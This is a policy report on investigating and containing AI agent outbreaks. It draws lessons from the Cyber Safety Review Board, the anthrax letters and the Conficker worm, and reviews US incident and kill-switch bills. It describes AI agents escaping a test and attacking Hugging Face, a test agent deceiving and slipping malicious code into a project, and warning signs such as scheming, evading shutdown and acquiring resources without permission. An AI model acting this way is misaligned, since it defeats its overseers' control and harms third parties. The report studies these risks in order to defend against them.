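The job of explaining that went to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Experts had been calling for a body like the NTSB for computer incidents since 1991, according to a report on a 2021 workshop at Harvard's Belfer Center. Participants thought existing investigations fell short. Many incidents, such as a company accidentally exposing its customers' data, involve no crime for police to investigate. Private investigators work for the victim, who usually wants a cheap repair and may prefer not to learn too much if a lawsuit is likely. Regulators sometimes dig deeper but rarely share what they find.

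President Biden created the board by executive order in May 2021, after Russian spies broke into government networks through software from SolarWinds. The order placed the board in the Department of Homeland Security and told it to review that campaign first. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, and then Lapsus$, a group of hackers who extorted large companies.

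Its third review, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), covered the Microsoft theft. The board agreed that the hackers were linked to China, but blamed their success on a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The company had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a replacement caused a major outage, and had no alert for old ones. A separate flaw let a consumer key unlock business accounts. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked.

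The board had no power to issue subpoenas, but Microsoft cooperated. In September 2023 the company had said the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a software crash. It had no such file containing the key, and the board had to ask repeatedly before the company corrected its statement in March 2024. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key.

No regulator ordered Microsoft to make changes, but it promised to adopt the board's recommendations and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It had already started a security programme in November 2023, five months before the board published its report, so criticism from customers and Congress probably contributed to these changes too.

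The board's members included officials from the FBI and the NSA, which spend much of their time pursuing adversaries. These officials had different instructions on the board, and they helped produce an account of a company's failures. The causes investigators find may therefore depend more on what they are asked to explain than on which agency employs them.

### A board that was easy to close

The board had weaknesses. At a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing in January 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler pointed out that its members had other full-time jobs (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Wheeler compared the board to an NTSB run by the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta Air Lines.

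Wheeler opposed giving this board subpoena power, because companies on it could have used it against competitors, but thought an independent board with full-time investigators should have it. John Miller, representing the technology industry, wanted a guarantee that material given to the board could not be used in lawsuits or enforcement. That would make companies more willing to talk, though it could also help them avoid being held responsible for their mistakes. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thought the board was least useful when it studied particular hacker groups, since others already did that.

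In January 2025, as the second Trump administration took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying campaign inside American telephone companies. The review stopped without a published report. The search for culprits continued, and that same month the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over the campaign.

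Congress created the NTSB by law, so a president cannot end its investigations as easily as those of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which existed only by executive order. Anyone who wants a similar board for AI would have to address this weakness.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax case is the best evidence that a criminal inquiry can also examine wider problems. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died.

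The FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked on the case together. Doctors needed to know quickly who had been exposed, while the FBI needed evidence that would stand up in court, but the same interview or sample often served both purposes. The agencies later developed joint training for such cases.

Officials made a serious mistake even with health experts involved. They assumed that sealed envelopes would not leak, so a mail-sorting centre in Washington stayed open after a contaminated letter had passed through it. Two of its workers died. Health agencies then offered antibiotics to thousands of people, and the centre closed for decontamination. Within weeks, the agencies understood how the spores were spreading, years before the FBI identified a suspect it could build a case against.

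The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the Attorney General publicly called a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent and in 2008 received a settlement worth nearly $6 million. By then the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

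Much of the argument rested on genetics. The spores in the letters included several unusual variants. Scientists developed tests for four of the mutations involved and ran the tests on more than 1,000 samples collected from laboratories. Eight samples had all four mutations, and the FBI traced each of those samples to a flask that Ivins kept.

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined this work in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011). Their committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and the rest of the evidence was never tested at trial.

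Two main reforms of laboratory security followed. In June 2002, eight months after the last letters, Congress required laboratories holding dangerous germs or toxins to register and their staff with access to pass background checks. Previously, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received these materials. This was long before the FBI identified Ivins, so the criminal inquiry's conclusions cannot explain the 2002 law.

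The criminal inquiry into Ivins exposed a weakness in the whole system, and regulators responded to it. Ivins had kept access to anthrax for years after the 2002 law, despite a history of serious mental health problems. In 2012, new federal rules required laboratories to assess whether staff were suitable before letting them work with the most dangerous agents, and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

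The remedies still addressed the kind of threat that had prompted them. Background checks and monitoring can stop a malicious insider, but they do little about honest mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories for years because its staff believed they had killed the spores.

### How far the three cases support the claim

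| Case | Who led | Cause named | Main remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA 800 | FBI | None; no evidence of a crime | None | 16 months to close the inquiry |
| TWA 800 | NTSB | Exploding fuel vapour, probably ignited by a short circuit | FAA rules on ignition sources and flammable tanks | 4 years to the finding, 12 to the main rule |
| Anthrax | CDC and other health agencies | Spores leaking from sealed mail | Antibiotics, closures and decontamination | Weeks |
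| Anthrax | FBI | A scientist with access to anthrax | Suitability checks and monitoring | 7 years to name Ivins, 11 to the rule |
| Microsoft | Microsoft and federal agencies | A Chinese spying group | Blocking the stolen key | Weeks |
| Microsoft | Cyber Safety Review Board | Avoidable errors at Microsoft | Voluntary changes by Microsoft | Under 10 months to the report |

Each body mostly answered the question it existed to answer, as the theories of naming and agency power both predict. But their answers did not contradict each other. The FBI never claimed that a bomb had destroyed Flight 800, and the Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that Chinese spies had stolen the emails.

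The simplest explanation for why the FBI named a culprit for the anthrax letters but not for the TWA Flight 800 explosion is that the first was a crime and the second an accident. The FBI and NTSB inquiries into Flight 800 are a fairer comparison because both covered the same event. The FBI's control affected what evidence the NTSB could use and when, but apparently not the cause the NTSB found.

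Skills may also matter more than the type of agency. ATF is a police body, yet its fire investigators correctly blamed the fuel tank. The NTSB, a safety agency, can find that a person was responsible. It concluded that a co-pilot's actions brought down EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, but it did not determine why he acted that way.

Three famous cases cannot show how often any of this happens. They are well documented partly because they were controversial, and Senate committees rarely examine cases in which agencies cooperated smoothly. In all three, a second group of investigators also kept working, so we can't tell what would have happened if the search for a culprit had been the only inquiry. Salt Typhoon comes closer to that situation. The government imposed sanctions, but the public got no report from the board on how the hackers had succeeded.

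The NTSB's right to keep investigating when another agency leads may therefore be a more useful precedent for an AI agent outbreak than its right to lead, but CAISI has neither right.

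## An outbreak with no company behind it

The investigators of TWA Flight 800 could question Boeing, and OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face. In some outbreaks, there would be no company to question or to shut the agents down. The agents might run on an open-weight model that a stranger has modified, or on a stolen copy of a closed model, using rented and hijacked computers in a dozen countries.

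The model's developer would usually still exist. The publisher of an open-weight model could explain how it trained the model, and a company whose model had been stolen would have good reason to help. But neither could switch off the copies, and neither would have records of what the agents were doing. Any records would be scattered across strangers' machines, unlike the transcripts that METR read at OpenAI.

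Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed part of this problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals first misused a fictional model whose developer had government backing. Then an open-weight rival with the same abilities appeared, and the players lost the leverage they had over the first developer. People were still directing those attacks, whereas in an outbreak officials would have no developer to pressure and no criminal to arrest.

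### The Conficker worm

Defenders have fought self-spreading software without its author's help before. In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to infect Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, reports that on 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing a monitoring system run by the research institute SRI International, mostly because of older malware. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour.

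SRI estimated that the worm had infected 1 to 1.5 million computers by late December. Estimates of the peak go as high as 15 million, and nearly all are above five million. The victims included the British, French and German militaries.

To get instructions, the worm on each infected computer generated a list of 250 random-looking domain names every day and tried to contact them. Its author only had to register one of the names and put new code there. The worm accepted only code with the author's digital signature, so defenders could not use the same method to make it delete itself.

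But researchers who reverse-engineered the worm calculated the same names in advance, registered them first and pointed them at sinkholes. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, reports that one security company was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money.

On 3 February 2009, ICANN, Microsoft, security researchers, law enforcement and the companies that run .com, .org and other domain endings met in Atlanta and agreed to work together to block the domain names the Conficker worm used. They became known as the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

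The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, spread over more than 100 domain endings. Each computer tried 500 of them. If it chose at random, it had a 1 in 100 chance of trying any particular name, so about 10,000 out of a million computers could try a single name that the defenders had missed. The group had less than three weeks to win over registries, the organisations that run domain endings, in more than 100 countries.

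The group blocked the names on 1 April, when the new scheme began. By then nearly a million computers had already received the new version, some of them because the group had missed a few of the older names in March. A week later the author used direct connections between infected computers to install fake antivirus software, in the last update the Rendon Group recorded.

### Volunteers without authority

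About a dozen people, largely self-selected, made the working group's main decisions by consensus. They deferred at first to Microsoft's representative and later to Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar. Neither man could give orders. One member told the Rendon Group that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do" because the volunteers would have quit.

The review draws on interviews with 15 members. Route Fifty's *Is government the odd man out in cyber defense?* (2011) reports that the review's conclusions are not necessarily the group's, although the core members thought the review had substantial value.

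Blocking a domain name was up to the registry that ran its ending. Most registries cooperated voluntarily, including China's, which agreed quickly. Piscitello notes that some required a court order, and that even a day's delay could hamper the response because the list of names changed daily.

The US government did more than the "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge" that one member described. The FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department had been monitoring the worm before the group formed, and the government funded SRI's research. In February 2009, The Washington Post's *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* quoted a researcher as saying that law enforcement was trying to find out who held some of the domains. But the government's computer emergency team didn't join the group's mailing list until mid-March, and members complained that they gave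 officials information and got little back.

Members disagreed about whether the government should have done more. Several thought it should support such a group but not lead it, because American leadership would politicise cooperation with other countries.

Under today's division of cyber roles, CISA would lead help for victims. That would clear up some of the confusion, but CISA would still have no authority over a foreign registry, and it would have to persuade many of the same companies that the volunteers did.

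### What defenders could do without the author

When the review came out, nobody had publicly identified Conficker's author. Researchers had suspected a criminal gang and a foreign state. They had also suspected somebody in Ukraine, because the first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard. Defenders blocked the domain names Conficker used without knowing who wrote it. Officials facing an AI agent outbreak could likewise begin containment before they know who or what is responsible.

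The working group was much less successful at cleaning infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, its older versions were still on 5 to 13 million machines. Chapman (2011) reported in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* that the defenders had cut off the worm's creators, but its code remained on infected computers. Microsoft later called the outcome a partial win for the criminals, but credited the working group with laying the foundation for the company's later botnet takedowns.

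This failure would matter more with AI agents. A computer infected with Conficker did little harm while it waited for orders, but agents could keep acting without orders. Several people told the Rendon Group that police work might be the only way to end a threat like Conficker permanently. If no one controls the agents any longer, arresting the person who started them would leave every copy running.

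The defenders may also have been lucky. The review suggests that the author might have been scared off by publicity and did not seem to try very hard. There is no good reason to expect publicity to have the same effect on AI agents.

Agents would be easier to contain than Conficker in one respect. Conficker could run on almost any Windows computer, but the most capable models need data centres, whose owners notice unpaid bills. Smaller models could spread more widely but would probably be less capable.

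### An invented outbreak

In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, somebody downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards, tells a group of agents to make money online, and then loses access to them. On Monday morning there are 20 copies of the model, and the number doubles every day.

On Monday, the accounting firm from the earlier example finds an intruder in its network and reports a hack to CISA. A German cloud company closes six accounts that someone opened with stolen cards. It wipes the servers, as it would after any fraud, destroying the agents' notes. By midnight there are 40 copies.

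On Tuesday, the FBI obtains the records for the server used to attack the accounting firm. The account is in the name of a retired teacher whose identity the AI agents stole. There are now 80 copies of the agent.

On Wednesday, when there are 160 copies of the model, CISA notices that 30 victims have described similar break-ins. A Brazilian company finds the model's files on a hijacked server. The model is Chinese, so intelligence analysts begin to look for a link to Beijing.

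On Thursday, UK AISI runs the recovered model and its software on a sealed network. It finds an instruction to make money and no sign of later orders from a person. This makes spying less likely, but does not prove that nobody is in control. The White House sets up a coordination group. There are now 320 copies of the model.

On Friday, cloud companies search their systems for the same files, banks cancel the cards, and online services reset the stolen passwords. There would be 640 copies by midnight, but the defenders remove three-quarters of them, leaving 160.

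If the defenders then stop work for the weekend and the remaining copies keep doubling, there will be 640 by Sunday night. To shrink a population that doubles daily, they have to remove more than half of it every day. A real outbreak would probably slow as the agents ran short of money or suitable computers, but the defenders couldn't count on that in the first week.

### Who can cut the agents off

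Private companies control most of what the agents need, and their contracts with customers usually allow them to act. Governments can compel some of these companies to act, mainly within their own borders.

| What the agents use | Who can cut it off directly | US authority | Authority elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | The cloud company, under its terms of service | Police can seize servers and data with a warrant | Police and courts act under national law; EU cyber authorities can also give cloud companies binding security instructions |
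| Domain names | The registry, or the company that sold the name | Courts can give orders to US registries, including the one that runs .com | National registries follow local law; the UK's suspends names at the request of police, while others want a court order |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, under their fraud rules | Courts can order seizures; the Treasury can freeze the assets of people it has sanctioned | Police and courts can freeze accounts under national law |
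| Stolen passwords and keys | The service that issued them, or the account's owner | CISA can order federal civilian agencies to act, but not most private companies | EU cyber authorities can instruct organisations they supervise; the UK's National Cyber Security Centre can only advise |
| Hijacked computers | The owner, or the company that hosts or connects the machine | The FBI can act with a warrant | National police can act if local law allows it |

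The measures in each row have gaps. An exchange can freeze cryptocurrency it holds for a customer, but it generally cannot freeze coins in a wallet the agents control. A cloud company can close an account without knowing that the same agents have another account with a competitor.

The response is also slower when servers are in other countries. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, must keep a contact point open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve computer data. But preserving data does not shut down a server, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

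After Conficker, ICANN created a fast procedure through which some registries can get permission to depart from their contracts during a security emergency. Chatham House, a British think tank, wants international organisations to prepare similar procedures for AI crises, which they could use without waiting for a new treaty. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's standards committee TC260 has adopted a four-stage approach to AI emergencies that the country already uses for natural disasters and epidemics.

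### What depends on the name

Some steps make sense whether officials call the event a botnet, a cyberattack or an AI failure. Victims should fix the flaw that let the intruder in and replace stolen passwords. Cloud companies should close fraudulent accounts, but save an image of each server before wiping it. Everyone should share technical traces that might help others find more copies of the agent. None of this requires knowing who started the outbreak, and much of it is routine fraud prevention.

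Other decisions depend heavily on the name:

- **How long to watch a server.** Detectives and intelligence officers may want to leave it running in case its operator logs in. If there is no operator, the delay only gives the agents time to spread.
- **Who sees the evidence.** Prosecutors may keep it for a trial and intelligence agencies may classify it, while cloud companies everywhere need it to find other copies.
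- **Whether to ask China for help.** In the invented outbreak, the model's Chinese developer could be a useful source of advice. Officials who suspected a Chinese attack would hesitate to call.
- **When to stop.** The FBI could close its case after convicting the person who launched the agents. The outbreak would be over only when no working copies remained.

The name would therefore probably have little effect on the first accounts that companies closed, but it could greatly affect whether the defenders found the rest.

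### When to declare an emergency

At some point, officials have to decide that ordinary fraud prevention is not enough. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, they list seven warning signs:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals
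- manipulating people
- deception
- avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- applying a badly learned goal in a new situation
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

Investigators would struggle to detect several of these signs without a developer's records. A cloud company can spot a stolen payment card, but it cannot tell whether a customer's model no longer behaves as it originally did.

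The warning scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures do not work. At Level 1, warning signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

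In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2, including the Hugging Face break-in and the agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public project during UK AISI's tests. Yet the institute found three warning signs in the UK case alone (deception, manipulation and unauthorized acquisition of resources), which meets one of the criteria for Level 4. The institute may have chosen the lower level because the incidents were few and UK AISI had found no resulting harm. A government using the scale would need to know whether meeting one criterion is enough to assign a level or whether all of them must apply.

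Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead sorts incidents by how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict:

| Class | What responders might do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate particular systems, up to a single data centre |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network |
| 2 | Shut down critical infrastructure, including power, to prevent an even greater catastrophe |

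The hypothetical outbreak resembles what Gruetzemacher calls a "swarm", a large number of fairly unsophisticated agents that are hard to eradicate because they are so widely spread. Class 1 measures might not reach agents on machines outside the authorities' control. The measures would also do far more damage than closing the right accounts, because the outbreak involves a few hundred copies among millions of cloud customers.

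The classes help officials match a response to a threat, but not decide when to move up a class. An incident belongs in Class 1 if it is serious enough to justify Class 1 measures, which is what officials would be arguing about.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing agents from eliminating them. If responders lift their restrictions while dormant copies remain, the outbreak can start again. The Conficker defenders similarly had to keep blocking domain names because millions of computers were still infected, and some national registries eventually stopped helping to block the newest version.

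In a RAND report, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for declaring an emergency and no shared way for governments and developers to recognise a loss of control. They argue that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system takes over many resources before anyone notices. They recommend better tracking of computing resources and ask governments to consider mandatory reporting.

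The missing threshold could delay a response. Shamir and colleagues report that in the European exercises, players without agreed triggers spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. In the invented outbreak, the number of copies would double each day the debate continued.

A useful threshold would rely on what responders can observe before they know the cause. They could count the copies and the countries affected, and measure how quickly the agents return after removal. For instance, an emergency response could begin if the number of copies kept rising for two days despite removals, whatever officials thought was behind it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a sequence of eight criteria for the related decision of when to involve other countries.

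### What AI experts could still do

Most of an AI regulator's usual remedies would not work. If the EU's AI Office ordered a company to withdraw an open-weight model from the market, that might reduce new downloads but would not stop the existing copies. Requiring developers to shut down their models would not stop those copies either.

AI experts would still be valuable as investigators. They could compare recovered files with published models to identify the original model and see what someone had changed. They could also test a copy in isolation to learn what it does when it loses its internet connection or its money. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before its release, so if agents were using that model, both would already know a good deal about its abilities.

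Safety institutes could also help defenders get access to capable AI. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026), an opinion article, argues that defenders need the most advanced models to find and fix flaws as quickly as agents exploit them. A safety institute that already worked with the developers could arrange exceptions for trusted responders before an outbreak, so that commercial models would not refuse their requests the way they refused Hugging Face's.

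Police and intelligence agencies working alone might misread the evidence. An investigator used to human hackers could mistake messages between two copies of a model for a conversation between conspirators, or spend weeks looking for a person behind an identity an agent had invented. The instructions someone gave the agents at the start could be the best evidence of human intent, but an investigator would have to tell them apart from the plans the agents wrote for themselves.

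A search for malicious programs could also miss ordinary-looking text, such as notes and passwords. If these remain on a cleaned server, another agent might use them to resume the attack, as one did with leftover keys and code at OpenAI in July.

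## Proposals for who should be in charge

Most American proposals for dealing with runaway AI would give a federal department new powers over AI developers. Others would create an independent body to investigate incidents, or leave more of the work to the states. Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

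### Homeland Security and the kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to shut down a model. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto an order.

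Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary could act once a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
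- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without authorization.

Only the second kind requires anyone to suffer harm, so the bill covers much more than the state reporting laws do. But all four kinds exclude red-teaming "or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. However, it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test was still running. Congress could rule out that argument by ending the exception as soon as a system acts on computers outside the test.

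The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. An internal prototype has no outside users and earns nothing. OpenAI would presumably qualify through its commercial models, and the secretary could argue that the bill therefore also covers its unreleased models, but the text does not clearly say so.

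The secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off particular users, or take a milder step in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and CISA would verify that it had complied, with an on-site inspection if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

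Companies would also have to maintain the technical ability to shut their models down. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that no current law guarantees they could do so if a system escaped human control.

A shutdown order is only useful if the company that receives it can stop the agents. In an interview described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill and pointed to hacks by advanced closed-weight models. The bill would help most in those cases. If agents were running on copies of an open-weight model, the developer couldn't do anything about them. A cloud company that had rented them servers could do a great deal, but the secretary's power probably wouldn't cover that company because it wouldn't be operating the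 model.

The bill's reporting deadline is also long. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff caught agents scanning its internal network. If the bill had been in force and the scanning had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI could still have waited until 12 July to report it, a day after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's computers.

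Alejandro Ortega's 2025 paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems*, would require developers to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and to notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident. The agency would then help them revise their safety procedures. In the invented outbreak described earlier, which began with 20 copies and doubled every day, there would be 40 copies after 24 hours and more than 650,000 after 15 days, if the agents could find enough machines. But Ortega's scheme covers only incidents after deployment, so it might have missed an internal prototype like the one at OpenAI.

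Lieu's bill would give CISA strong investigative powers, including subpoenas for documents and testimony, but less reason to use them to find out why a model had misbehaved. After an order, the secretary would have to tell Congress the basis for the decision, the actions required and the company involved, but not the cause of the misbehaviour. CISA specialises in network security and is still short of hundreds of staff, so it would probably be better at checking that a model was switched off than at working out what its training had taught it.

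### A regulator in the Commerce Department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main control on developers | Who tests the models | Status on 4 December 2026 |
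|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety and transparency duties, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Independent verification organisations | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding government safety standards | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, published on 2 December |

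**The FRONTIER Act** began as a bipartisan bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, took the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same four categories of critical safety incident as the state laws but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights would count, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. The definition of a foundation model also includes models that a developer uses only in-house, so those would not be exempt.

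But a frontier model must still have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train, as in California. The July text would let the regulator raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would need a new law to cover them.

After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such rules would directly address a cause of the July attack, whereas an incident report only helps after containment has failed.

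**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest and would end CAISI's dependence on developers' goodwill. Its sponsors said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it would require incident reporting and give the government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development.

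The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could greatly help the accounting firm from the earlier example, which would struggle to show under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that anyone intended the break-in. The firm would still need to know whose model had attacked it.

The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have no evaluators inside the company to explain what had gone wrong. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

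A Commerce regulator would be well placed to find flaws in training and containment, but might overlook its own mistakes. If agents running on a model it had approved under the MONITOR Act later started an outbreak, the regulator would have to investigate the developer, and a thorough investigation might show that its own review was too weak. UK AISI faced a similar conflict in July, when it investigated agents that had escaped from its own test.

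The regulator would also learn little from developers about an outbreak that criminals had started with a model downloaded two years earlier. The useful evidence would be on victims' computers and in payment records, which the FBI and CISA are better at obtaining.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have put a programme in the Energy Department rather than Commerce. The programme would have covered loss of control, scheming by AI systems and weaponization by foreign adversaries, so one department would have looked at both design failures and attacks. The bill also used the threshold of 10^26 operations, and any change would have needed Congress's approval.

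In September, Senator John Kennedy was planning his own kill-switch bill, Hawley had a safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### An independent investigator

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body with technical experts and the power to compel evidence. Unlike METR, which needed OpenAI's consent, it would not need the developer to agree.

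The idea of an NTSB for AI predates the break-in. OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB* (2023) suggested that the AI Incident Database might already do much of the job, and urged organisations that use AI to log and analyse accidents systematically. A public database costs little to run and can show patterns across many incidents. But it contains only what companies and journalists disclose, so it could not have revealed the dozens of losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to California but had not made public.

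The president nominates the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The chair needs a separate confirmation. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary appoint the head of the new AI regulator.

Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in 1974 because its investigators might have to criticise the department's decisions. An AI board would need the same independence from whichever agency approved or tested models. The NTSB's independence did not stop President Trump from removing its vice chairman in May 2025, but a board created by law would still be harder to close than the Cyber Safety Review Board was.

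To be useful in an outbreak, the board would need to start work before anyone had agreed on a cause. It might step in whenever an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an outside computer, even if no one was hurt. The board could take brief reports of every case and choose a few to investigate fully. A fixed damage threshold would exclude near misses, which often offer the best chance to learn before a disaster.

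Cost is probably the weakest of several objections. Fifty investigators at $400,000 each, enough to attract people with other offers from AI companies, would cost $20 million a year, which is the maximum fine under Lieu's bill for ignoring a shutdown order for one day. Finding fifty people with the right skills and no financial ties to a developer might be harder than paying them.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. A full account of an outbreak might teach other attackers how to escape a sandbox, or reveal how intelligence agencies traced the agents. The board could publish its findings on causes and put working exploits in a restricted annex. It would need security clearances and its own right to see classified evidence. Otherwise, an intelligence agency could keep important evidence from the board by classifying it.

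Companies also worry that anything they tell investigators will end up in court. Aviation law partly addresses this by barring the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)), although litigants can still use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule could help an AI board get frank answers. It should protect the board's conclusions and perhaps voluntary interviews, but not the underlying records. Otherwise, a company would have an incentive to hand the board everything, including training logs, to keep it from victims.

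Criminal inquiries would overlap with the board's work. Employees might refuse to talk to the board while the FBI was deciding whether to charge them, and prosecutors might object to the release of evidence before a trial. Such objections hampered safety investigators in the Flight 800 inquiry. An AI board would need a legal right to copies of evidence from the start, even when the FBI had priority.

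The board's greatest weakness is that it would have to rely on other agencies to contain the outbreak and on a regulator or legislature to make its recommendations binding. It might also pay too little attention to any culprit, because other companies can learn more from a report about bad containment than from one about a single determined criminal.

### A stronger role for the states

California can act without waiting for Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 told officials to recommend a definition of a critical safety incident that would cover events like the July break-in. The order cannot change SB 53 by itself, so lawmakers would have to adopt the new definition.

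The Institute for Law & AI has proposed amending SB 53. A wider definition of reportable incidents would bring in more reports, but California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to investigate them. If lawmakers gave it that power, it could ask why agents had escaped and check whether the developer had fixed the problem, but it would need staff who could understand the answers. Letting the office warn other developers about a shared weakness would cost less and might prevent more harm.

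New York and Illinois currently use California's definition. If California alone broadened it, a developer might have to report an incident to California but not to New York. That burden would be small compared with the benefit of an extra report. Differences in emergency powers would cause more trouble, since one state might want a model kept running for study while another sued to shut it down.

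States also have the strongest record so far. Their attorneys general obtained subpoenas and filed a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack while federal agencies said little. But a state lacks the federal government's authority to gather foreign intelligence or ask another country's police to seize a server. Its lawyers also tend to look for a broken promise or a careless decision by a company they can sue, so they would have much less to do in an outbreak with no company behind it.

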